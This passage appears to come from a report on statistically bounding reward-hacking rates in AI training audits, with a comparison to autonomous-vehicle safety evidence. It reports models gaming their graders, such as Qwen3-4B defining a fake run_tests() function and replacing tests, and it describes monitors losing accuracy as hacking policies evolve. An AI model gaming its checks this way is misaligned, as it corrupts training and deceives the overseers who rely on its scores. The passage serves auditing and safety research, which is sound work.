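| 100 | 110% | 44% | 88% | 39% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% | 23% | 44% |

According to EleutherAI, the estimates at the first three checkpoints were two to five orders of magnitude too low. Later estimates were too high, sometimes giving impossible rates above 100%. For the four late exploits, the estimate at checkpoint 25 was close to the measured rate, but the rest of the table is so noisy that this could easily be luck.

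The early estimates failed because the model mostly hacked in a way that the donor's openings almost never led to. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the observed hacks followed reasoning that contained no word such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass", compared with 17% at checkpoint 44. The early hacks looked like accidents, in which ordinary reasoning happened to produce code that triggered the flaw.

Suppose the model also hacks by accident in 0.05% of attempts, after an opening that the donor writes only once in a million attempts. A thousand samples from the donor will almost certainly miss this route, and the estimate stays at 1 in 200,000, about 100 times too low. If a sample does include it, the weight is 500 and the estimate jumps to 50%. The method is correct on average over a huge number of repetitions, but nearly every individual estimate is too low, which is the dangerous direction for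 an auditor. EleutherAI concludes that importance sampling alone can't certify that a training run is unlikely to produce hacks.

The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. For each kind of exploit, the researchers fitted a line to the estimates from the first two or three checkpoints and used its slope to predict whether the hack rate would ever exceed 10%. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen exploit that emerged has a steeper slope than one that didn't. The AUC was 1.00 with the donor's openings, 0.82 with openings from a donor of a different model family, and 0.52, about the same as guessing, with openings that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote on request. The trend may have been more useful because it tracks deliberate hacking, which was growing from the start even while accidents made up most of the visible hacks.

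The researchers stress that the test was easy. Hacks emerged in 6 cases and didn't in 10, but only 2 of those 10 came from the model trained on exploits, and the other 8 came from models trained on unrelated data. A rule based only on whether the model had trained on exploits would have scored 0.90. The perfect score therefore shows little more than that the slopes ranked that model's two exploits that didn't emerge below the six that did. A team in the middle of a training run has a harder problem, since it has to tell which exploits will emerge within a single run, including ones it hasn't thought of.

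### Repeating the audit during training

The team has to renew the bound as the policy changes, and how often depends on how fast a hack can spread. In Prime Intellect's runs, the hidden word rose from near zero to about half of the responses in roughly 20 steps. If "near zero" means 1%, the odds grew by about 26% per step. At that pace, a policy with a hack rate of 0.1% would reach about 1% after 10 steps and about 50% after 30. A team that audited every 50 steps could find no hacks at one audit and find the policy hacking in most responses at the next. Hacks may well spread more slowly in large runs, so it is better for the team to estimate the pace from its own earlier runs in which a hack spread.

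In a run with 256 episodes per step, an audit of 3,000 episodes every 10 steps would use more episodes than the training itself. The alternative is to run the detector on the training episodes, which already come from the current policy. One clean step of 256 episodes gives an upper bound of 1.2% on the exploit rate. Twelve clean steps give a bound of 0.1%, but only on the average rate over those steps. If the odds of an exploit were growing by 10% per step, the rate in the last step could be as high as 0.16%.

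A change to the tasks, their order, the learning rate or the number of attempts per task should prompt a new audit even if none is scheduled, because each can change when hacking begins. A stall in honest progress should also prompt one, because a hack then has the least competition. To detect a stall, the team needs a stricter test that isn't used in the reward. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on programming problems with exploitable tests. Its score on those tests rose to 86%, while its score on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%.

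A new clean audit bounds the current checkpoint's hack rate and can also provide evidence about the rate before training. Under the first growth rule, 50 steps multiply a small hack rate by 117. If 3,000 episodes at step 50 are clean, any hack that training has been reinforcing must have started below about 0.00085%. The original audit would have needed about 350,000 clean episodes to show that. But under the second rule, a hack that started at 0.001% would have had only a 12% chance of occurring at least once in those 50 steps, so the later audit would provide almost no evidence about it.

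A run of zeros is also weak evidence of a safe trend, as EleutherAI's four late exploits show. Questioning the model may give an earlier warning. Beigi and colleagues showed each checkpoint a solution and asked whether it solved the task, whether the tests would accept it and how it might exploit them. Scores on these questions rose before hacks became common and predicted later hacking better than the current hack rate did. When they switched the reward to the complete tests, hacking subsided but the scores stayed high, and hacking came back quickly once the flawed tests returned. So finding no hacks just after the tests are fixed doesn't prove that the policy has lost the ability to hack.

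The detector also needs a new check at each audit. In some of the Qwen3-4B runs, the researchers penalized or removed episodes that a monitor flagged. In the runs where the model still learned to hack, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the start and end of training. There were few runs, but a sensitivity measured before training may be too high for the policy that training produces. The team should therefore remeasure sensitivity on hacks written in the current policy's style before dividing the new bound by it.

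## Estimating rates too low to observe directly

When no reward hacks are observed in n episodes, a valid upper confidence bound on their rate can't be much below 3/n, so the Jeffreys limit of 1.9/n is not a valid confidence bound. Colombi and colleagues prove a similar minimum for bounds that cover many unseen categories at once. For a single category, this minimum is about 3/n.

An auditor can learn more from the same budget only if she records more than whether each episode was a hack and accepts an extra assumption. She could test the steps of an exploit separately, extrapolate from the environments where a hack was most probable, or calculate probabilities from the model itself.

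### Testing an exploit in stages

Some exploits take several steps. An agent might have to find the grader's files, work out what they check, write a fake result and get it past an integrity check. If each step rarely succeeds, the full sequence is so rare that an audit of complete episodes would almost never contain it. The auditor can instead prepare a starting state for each step, as if the agent had just finished the previous one, and run the policy several times from there.

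Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculate the upper bound that such tests support when every run fails. In their example, a task has four stages and the agent fails all ten runs at each. They use 97.5% confidence, so they consider every combination of stage success rates that would produce this record at least 2.5% of the time. Among these combinations, the chance of passing all four stages is highest when the success rate at each is 8.8%, which gives an upper bound of 0.088⁴, or about 0.006%.

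Forty clean runs of the complete task would give a bound of 8.8%. Reaching 0.006% that way would take about 61,000 clean runs.

A policy gets many attempts, though, and how quickly the risk grows depends on what happens after a failure. Under what the paper calls full reset, each failure sends the agent back to the start, so it needs four successes in a row. Over B attempts, each at a single stage, such a streak can begin in B − 3 places, so the chance of completing the task is at most (B − 3) × 0.006%. This bound stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. It is slightly too high because a new streak can start only after the previous one has failed, and a computer-assisted proof raises the limit to 185 attempts.

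If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total. At a success rate of 8.8% per stage, the chance of at least four successes is 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven. The same forty failures therefore limit the completion risk to 1% only for up to ten attempts.

| What a failure erases | Attempts supported at a risk of 1% | Growth of a small risk if attempts double |
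|---|---|---|
| All progress | 169 (185 by the computer-assisted proof) | about 2 times |
| Progress since a checkpoint after stage two | 20 | about 4 times |
| Nothing | 10 | up to 16 times |

The middle row applies the paper's general counting formula to a task with one checkpoint. The difference between the reset rules grows very large over long campaigns. To support a claim that the risk is at most 0.01% over a million attempts at a four-stage task, an auditor needs about 1,200 clean stage runs under full reset and about 16 million if the agent keeps all its progress.

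Within an episode, a coding agent is usually closer to the last row, because after a failed step it still has the files it found and the scripts it wrote. A fresh sandbox resets this progress between episodes, but an agent that makes dozens of tool calls could make ten attempts well before its first episode ends.

### Where stage testing can go wrong

The forty failures come from a 2024 capability test in which Phuong and colleagues gave two Gemini models tasks related to self-proliferation, such as setting up their own infrastructure. Both models failed every unguided run at all four stages of one task. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues developed their method for dangerous capabilities of this kind, so applying it to reward exploits is an inference.

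The method assumes that the stages are the only route to the goal and that the policy is never more likely to pass a stage in real use than from the prepared state, whatever happened earlier in the run. The stage tests can't check either assumption. The paper cites work by Højmark and colleagues in which estimates from separate milestones sometimes understated success on complete tasks. There is another reason to expect underestimates with reward hacks. A policy that chose to open the grader's files may well be inclined to cheat, whereas a policy that the auditor placed at that point may go back to honest work.

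The calculation fails when a single cause affects every attempt. Suppose the policy sets out to cheat in 5% of runs and passes every stage in those runs, but passes none in the rest. There is about a 13% chance that forty separate stage tests would all fail. The auditor would then calculate that a complete pass has a probability of at most 0.006%, when the true figure is 5%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a similar counterexample and note that stage tests have no advantage over complete runs if there is no limit on how the outcomes can depend on each other. Stage testing therefore makes more sense for exploits that the policy lacks the skill to use than for exploits it chooses not to use.

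Stages that the policy passes routinely also don't lower the bound. If two of the four steps were ordinary work, such as listing files, only the other two could lower it. Ten clean runs at each of those two would give a bound of 2.8% on a single pass.

If the team divided its 3,000 runs equally among four difficult stages and every run failed, the upper bound on the probability of a complete pass would be about one in a trillion at 95% confidence. That number depends far more on the assumption than on the 3,000 runs. It also covers only the exploit whose stages the auditor wrote down, because she can't prepare states for an exploit nobody has thought of.

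### Extrapolating from the most hack-prone environments

A vendor that audits 200 environments and sells 10,000 wants to know how bad the worst of the 10,000 could be. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address the same problem for chatbots, using a small sample of queries to estimate the highest risk among a much larger number of future ones.

They begin with the *elicitation probability* of each query, which is the probability p that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. In an audit, this corresponds to the hack rate within one environment. They convert each probability to a score,

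s = −log(−log p)

which rises with p and spreads out the very small values. They then take the ten highest scores in the sample and fit a straight line to them:

log(share of queries scoring above s) ≈ a × s + b

Extending the line to a share of one in n gives the forecast for the worst of n queries.

We can expect a straight line because of extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. Jones and colleagues argue that elicitation scores should follow one of these, the Gumbel pattern, in which the logarithm of the share of scores above a given value falls roughly in a straight line as that value rises.

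For example, suppose one query in 100 has a probability of at least one in 10⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If the straight line continues, the exponent falls by another third with every tenfold increase in queries. The forecast probability is then about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

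Jones and colleagues tested this on two Claude models and their base versions, using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries for dangerous chemical and biological information to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Fitting a normal distribution to all the scores, instead of a line to the top ten, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. For misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, fitting the line gave forecasts within a factor of ten 86% of the time.

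This performance is good for a forecast but poor for a safety bound, because an auditor who published such forecasts as upper bounds would be wrong about a third of the time. The exact binomial bound would be wrong at most 5% of the time.

### No points for the line

The method needs elicitation probabilities above zero. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated them as the model's probability of writing one particular harmful sentence, which requires no sampling. When they estimated the probabilities from sampled answers, they took 100 per query, and 500 if fewer than ten queries had shown the behaviour. In a clean audit, every environment has an observed rate of zero, so there are no points to fit.

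The auditor could calculate the probability that the policy writes a specific hack in each environment, such as the fake `run_tests()` function that Qwen3-4B learned to define, and extrapolate from those probabilities. The forecast would cover only that hack in roughly that wording. She could also extrapolate from a measure of near misses, such as the suspicion scores in *SWE-Marathon*, but then the judge's errors would affect the extrapolation.

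A behavior that never appears in a sample often still has a small positive probability. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, and to 74% at least once when it answered each one 10,000 times. They also found that innocent rewording could change a request's probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude, so even an accurate estimate for one prompt may not apply to a slightly different one. They used importance sampling, which required 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and used the results in an extreme-value forecast for new queries.

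### A rare kind of environment

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies two assumptions behind the straight line. The top of the distribution must stay straight up to the size of the forecast, and the sample must include the kinds of query that will later produce the highest scores.

They tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In an example they chose to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for the worst of 2,050 other prompts.

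In their analysis, random variation in the top ten scores tends to make the forecast too high, which may be why Jones and colleagues saw overestimates more often than underestimates. A curved tail can make the forecast too high or too low. The forecast is too low if the sample misses a rare, high-risk kind of query.

This last error is a serious problem for an audit, because environments with an exploit differ in kind from the rest. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, an agent moves through grid layouts, about 0.15% of which contain many traps. A sample of 96 layouts usually has none of these, while a set of 1,920 has about three. If 50 of the vendor's 10,000 environments share a faulty verifier template, a random sample of 200 could easily contain none of them. The line would then describe only how the policy behaves with sound verifiers.

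Schwarzer and Niekum conclude that no forecaster can fix this if the common inputs carry little information about the rare ones. They propose training the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold. Their method needs a large set of scored tasks during training, including some of the rare kind. It also produces a new policy, so a model's developer can use it, but someone auditing environments with a fixed policy cannot.

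### Estimates from activations

A language model turns its input into internal numbers, called activations, and uses them to score every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A rare output might never appear in a sample, but its score shows how far it was from being chosen.

Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simple version of this problem with small models that always output the highest-scoring token. They estimated how often a model outputs a given token on random inputs. They compared importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the token, with extrapolation from the model's scores. Importance sampling did better, and both methods did better than ordinary sampling.

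One of the extrapolation methods splits each activation into a part that favours the target token and a remainder, then combines parts from different inputs. With 3,000 real activations, this gives nine million artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the token. The method assumes the two parts are independent. If they aren't, some combinations would never occur with real inputs.

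Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose estimating a rare event's probability in levels. Their method starts with a population of activations and keeps those in which the target token comes closest to scoring highest. It copies these, moves the copies slightly at random, and repeats with a higher threshold until the target token scores highest. The estimate is the product of the shares that survived each level. If a tenth survive at each of seven levels, the estimate is one in ten million. Stage testing uses a similar multiplication, but here the levels lie inside the model and nobody has to prepare a state for each. The random moves need a fitted distribution of normal activations, and the accuracy of the estimate is limited by the quality of that fit.

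Parulekar and Liu compared the methods on tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They found the true values by running each model more than four billion times, which was feasible only because the models had one, two or four layers. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Combining parts of activations overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens. The method with levels was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token, and some estimates were far too low because the fitted distribution had the wrong shape.

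Wu and Hilton had ranked importance sampling higher, and part of the difference may come from how they scored it. They adjusted each method's estimates using the known true probabilities, which removed the zeros. An auditor doesn't know the true probabilities, so she couldn't correct an estimate of zero and might find it reassuring.

For an auditor, the method that tends to overestimate is probably the safest of these, but none of them is guaranteed to err in a particular direction. They also estimate the probability of one chosen token, while a reward hack can take thousands of tokens with tool results in between. Trusting them on a full episode with a frontier model would require a large extrapolation.

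### Guaranteed bounds on the wrong side

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) introduces a method that does offer a guarantee, but it gives a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer, not an upper bound. The method treats the possible answers to one prompt as a tree in which each branch is a possible next token. The model gives the probability of each branch, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that partial answer. Once a partial answer is harmful, every continuation of it counts as harmful too. The method searches for harmful partial answers and adds up their probabilities. Any it misses could only increase the total, so the true probability must be at least this high.

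The search uses activations to decide which branches to explore first. If the activations are a poor guide, the search finds fewer harmful branches, so the lower bound is less informative but still correct. The bound doesn't depend on a 95% confidence level, because the method calculates the probabilities instead of estimating them from samples.

In one test, Llama 3.2 3B was asked for software to break into a neighbour's Wi-Fi. Ordinary sampling with a budget of 1,000 tokens, enough for about 38 answers, produced no harmful answers, so the usual two-sided interval for the probability of a harmful answer ran from 0 to 9.2%. With the same budget, the tree search found harmful answers with a total probability of at least 0.000004%. The true probability could still be anywhere between 0.000004% and 9.2%, which differ by a factor of about two million.

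The guarantee applies only to what the detector counts as harmful. In this test, an answer counted as harmful if it named any of three software packages, whatever else it contained. An auditor would need a detector that can recognize a hack from a partial episode and rarely raises false alarms, because every false alarm would inflate what is meant to be a lower bound.

In principle, the same tree could give a guaranteed upper bound if one added up the probabilities of its complete harmless answers and subtracted the total from 1. This wouldn't work for long answers because each one is so improbable. If the likeliest token has a 90% probability at every step, the likeliest answer of 128 tokens has a probability of about one in 700,000. A thousand such answers would cover at most about 0.14% of the total, leaving an upper bound of 99.86%. Nazeri and colleagues still use the binomial interval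 for an upper bound.

A lower bound can still show that a policy's hack rate in an environment is above zero, which a record with no observed hacks cannot do. The search only has to find one hack that the policy has a positive probability of producing, and that hack also gives the auditor an exploit to repair.

### Choosing a method after a clean record

For the 200 environments, the team should still publish the 0.1% bound. It can use the other methods to decide where to look for exploits, or to support a separate claim about a particular exploit, with the added assumptions stated next to the number.

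| Method | What it needs | What it yields | Can the auditor trust it if nobody has seen a hack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clean audit | Independent episodes and a detector of known sensitivity | Guaranteed upper bound of about 3/n | Yes, for the policy and environments tested |
| Stage tests | A known exploit with fixed stages, realistic prepared states and no shared cause | Upper bound that holds only under these assumptions | Only for that exploit, and only if the assumptions are credible |
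| Extreme-value extrapolation | Positive hack probabilities in about ten environments and a sample with every important kind of environment | Estimate of the worst rate in a larger collection | No, if the probabilities come from sampled episodes. A calculated probability of one specific hack gives a rough forecast for that hack |
| Importance sampling | A way to make hacks more common and correct for it | Estimate of the hack rate | No, since it can miss the usual route to a hack and come out far too low |
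| Estimates from activations | Access to activations and a chosen output token | Estimate of that token's probability | Not yet, given tests on single tokens in models of up to four layers |
| Tree search | Token probabilities and a detector that works on partial outputs | Guaranteed lower bound for one prompt | Yes, as proof that the rate is above zero, but never as proof that it is low |

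## What failure-free miles show about autonomous vehicles

Judging the safety of autonomous vehicles from crash-free miles poses the same problem as judging an exploit rate from an audit that found no reward hacks. Fatal crashes are so rare that a test fleet can drive for years without one, and someone still has to decide whether the vehicles are safe enough. Researchers have studied this problem for longer than they have studied reward hacking, and one fleet has now driven far enough to test their predictions.

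### 275 million miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to show that they are at least as safe as people. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If every mile carries the same independent chance of a death, this is the zero-event formula with p = 1.09/100,000,000:

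n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) ≈ 275 million miles

The rule of three gives the same distance. A fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would cover about 22 million miles a year, so it would need 12.5 years without a death to cover that distance.

This would show only that the vehicles are no worse than human drivers. To show that they are better, the fleet has to drive until the gap between the two death counts is too large to be chance. For a true rate λ, a human rate H, 95% confidence and an 80% chance of success, Kalra and Paddock use

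n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842)/(H − λ))²

If the vehicles' death rate is 20% below the human one, n is about 11 billion miles. Over that distance, there would be about 99 deaths with the vehicles and about 124 with human drivers. The table gives the distances for three kinds of event and the time the fleet of 100 would take to drive them.

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
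|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than the human one, if no event occurs | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Its own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate below the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

Showing a 5% improvement in the death rate would take 215 billion miles, which the fleet would need nearly 10,000 years to drive. These figures are optimistic because they are based on a known, fixed human death rate. That rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so the benchmark can change while the fleet is still driving. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release. They recommended simulations, pilot programmes and regulation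 that changes as evidence comes in.

### Software that may fail once in a billion hours

The argument is older than self-driving cars. A requirement often quoted for civil airliners allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that this is less excessive than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

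Testing can't show that software meets the requirement. For an observer with no prior knowledge, software that has run for some time without failing has a 50% chance of running that long again, just as a second audit has a 50% chance of being clean. She would need a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years, to put the median time to failure at a billion hours. Butler and Finelli considered running many copies at once in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, 10,000 copies would take 114 years on average to produce the first failure. They thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

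Repairing faults as they appear helps less and less, because the common faults show up first and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini give test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 it was 70 times. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. An auditor who repairs exploits as they appear in ordinary episodes should expect the same pattern.

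Engineers also tried to reach tiny failure rates by multiplying larger ones. If two separately written programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, they fail together about once in ten billion hours. But Butler and Finelli note that the true rate of joint failure could be once in ten million hours, and a century of testing would probably not reveal it. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A team that multiplies the miss rates of its verifier and its monitor also assumes independence, but a hack that gets past one may well get past the other.

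### Prior confidence and new versions

Conservative Bayesian inference, which starts from a limited prior belief, can lower or raise the 275 million miles required. Zhao and colleagues, who introduced this calculation in a 2019 paper, give an example in which developers aim for a death rate 100 times lower than the human one. An assessor who is 90% confident before road testing that the developers have succeeded needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that the vehicles are at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who starts at 10% needs 476 million. The 90% confidence could come from a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop and that engineers can verify by conventional methods.

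One death removes most of this advantage. The classical requirement rises from 275 million to 435 million miles, while the assessor who started at 90% would need about 1.6 billion by the group's formula. The worst prior compatible with her belief is now one in which a good vehicle almost never kills anyone, so a death is strong evidence that this vehicle isn't good.

The 2020 paper adds a method for new software or a new city. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, those miles count in full and the new version needs none of its own. If she is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million miles of its own, and if she is 80% confident, it needs about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the old version's whole requirement because her strong prior belief was about the old version, and she believes only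 that the new one is probably no worse.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied how much detail the records need. Their example is a monitor that checks each manoeuvre a car plans and either allows it or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing something dangerous. As long as the monitor hasn't failed, the assessor needs the same number of failure-free decisions whether or not the log would distinguish these two failures.

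After one failure, the number of further clean decisions needed to restore the assessor's confidence depends heavily on whether the log records the type of failure. If it doesn't, the number is finite. If it does, and she has no grounds for thinking that a good monitor would ever fail in that way, no number is enough. If she can justify a tiny minimum rate for each type, the number is finite again, but after a very long clean record it can be about 1,000 times higher than with the less detailed log. Leaving out the type of failure can therefore make the conclusion far too optimistic, even though it may look like a neutral simplification.

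When an audit finds no hacks, recording only the count of zero loses no information in this respect. The team should still store enough detail to classify a hack, in case the next episode contains one. Salako and Muhammad also limit their results to the period between significant software updates.

### What 271 million driverless miles support

In 2016, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles. Its successor, Waymo, had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by December 2025 and 200 million by February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) links to a September report that puts the total at 271 million, almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated.

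There is now strong evidence that Waymo's vehicles have fewer ordinary crashes than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, compared about 50 million Waymo miles with human driving in the same four cities and years. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. At those rates, Waymo had about 64 crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 200, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

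The evidence on injuries is also strong. The IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo had found an 80% reduction over 7.1 million miles. Their 2025 study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash, and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). A separate comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for the overall driving population, and 90% fewer than for drivers of the newest cars. In September 2026, Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes, a reduction of 841, which implies about 185 crashes where its benchmark predicted about 1,025.

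The evidence on serious injuries is less certain because the counts are small. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) gives Waymo's rate over 68.6 million miles in Phoenix as 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, against a benchmark of 0.10. That is about one such crash where the benchmark predicts about seven, and a count that low would have only about a 1% chance at the benchmark rate. Across all its cities, Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). The reduction is probably real, but the benchmark is Waymo's own and the independent IIHS figures are inconclusive.

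The 271 million miles don't yet support a conclusion about deaths. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, we would expect about three deaths over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the 95% standard. But in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle, fell into the road and died after another car hit them. If we count this death and assume there were no others, the upper bound is 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, well above the human rate. If we exclude it because the Waymo vehicle didn't cause it, we should also exclude similar deaths from the human benchmark, which would lower the benchmark and require more miles.

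The required mileage still looks lower than the billions of miles suggested in 2016, because the improvement in injuries is around 80% instead of 20%. If the death rate is also 80% lower, about 580 million miles would give the fleet an 87% chance of passing a test that allows up to two deaths. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in at most the first nine months of 2026, so it could reach that total within a few years. But people's lives would already have depended on the vehicles for all of those miles, and the result would average over many versions of the software.

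### Where the comparison holds

A test is usually much shorter than the use it is meant to justify. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year. If autonomous vehicles replaced every driver and had a death rate exactly at the upper bound from 275 million miles without a death, they would kill about 32,700 people a year. A training run can likewise be hundreds of times longer than the audit before it.

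Changing the system also weakens old evidence in both fields. Suppose the auditor of the 200 environments has reached 94% confidence in the 0.1% bound, as in the earlier example with a 50% starting belief. The team then edits a shared grader, and she is 90% confident that the edit didn't raise the exploit rate. By the formula from Zhao and colleagues, her guaranteed confidence in the bound falls to about 70% for the edited set, and she needs about 2,300 new clean episodes to reach 95%.

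Reinforcement learning is a worse case than car software updates because it changes the policy at every step. With the same 50% starting belief, the old policy's record gives no guarantee about the new policy unless the auditor is more than 50% confident that the new one hacks no more often. A car company can argue that it designed an update to make the car safer, but training makes the policy better at earning reward. If hacks earn reward, the auditor would have trouble justifying even 50% confidence.

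Results also depend on where the test is done. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that test cases must be statistically representative of real use. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 35% below it in San Francisco and 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was small. Exploit rates could differ similarly across 200 environments, even if the pooled results contain no observed reward hacks.

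### What makes an audit easier

An audit takes far less time than a road test. At 25 miles per hour, driving 275 million miles takes 11 million hours. Even if each audit episode took an hour, 3,000 episodes would take 3,000 hours of computing, and the team could run many at the same time.

How much this helps depends on how many episodes the training run will use. Butler and Finelli show that testers can measure extremely low failure rates if a system rarely acts and each test is fast. Suppose a failure has a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring in ten hours of operation. If the system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time to find the failure is 16 days. For a flight computer that receives ten inputs a second, the expected time at the same test speed is more than a million years. A long training run resembles the flight computer because it uses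 episodes about as fast as an audit can produce them. A short fine-tuning run of 1,000 episodes is more manageable. Assuming that the policy doesn't change, the team would need about 58,000 clean episodes to show that the chance of any hack during that run is at most 5%.

The auditor also knows exactly how many episodes she ran, whereas autonomous-vehicle companies other than Waymo don't have to disclose comparable mileage, so researchers often can't calculate their crash rates. Deciding which crashes to count is hard too. IIHS researchers read 736 reports of crashes involving automated vehicles and judged that a person would typically have reported only 22% of them to the police.

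A complete log also lets the auditor replay an episode. When a car's safety monitor brakes and no crash follows, nobody can be sure the braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad describe how engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without it. If a monitor stops a suspicious episode in a sandbox, the auditor can restore the saved state, switch off the monitor and let the policy continue. She can also instruct the policy to cheat, a test with no safe equivalent on a public road.

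### What makes an audit harder

Society already lives with a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles from human driving, so a vehicle that beats it can reasonably be called an improvement. Reward hacking has no human benchmark against which to judge a hack rate of 0.1%. The team could compare that rate with the rate in an earlier set of environments that caused no trouble in training, but the same rate can be harmless with one exploit and ruinous with another.

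The auditor may also have no lesser failures to learn from. American roads had about 71 reported injuries and 174 reported crashes for every death in 2013, so researchers can say a lot about Waymo's injuries before they can say anything about deaths. In an audit, the closest equivalent to a nonfatal crash is an attempted hack that earns nothing, like the 132 unrewarded bypasses in *SWE-Marathon*, but the policy may never attempt one. Minor events can also mislead. Zhao and colleagues argue that a falling rate of disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from the car, is not a sound basis for safety claims.

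Reward hacks are easier to miss than road deaths. Minor crashes go unreported (one estimate cited by Kalra and Paddock is 60% of crashes and 25% of injuries), but a death nearly always leads to an investigation. The verifier scores a successful hack as a success, so a count of zero hacks needs a correction for detector sensitivity that a count of road deaths hardly needs.

The biggest difference is that a failure on the road doesn't make the same failure more likely to happen again. If a rare combination of glare and roadworks makes a car fail once in a billion miles, it will probably keep doing so at about that rate until the software or the roads change. Kalra and Paddock's constant rate is therefore a reasonable approximation. In reinforcement learning, the rate of an initially rare exploit can climb steeply, as it did when the Qwen3-4B policy learned to replace its tests.
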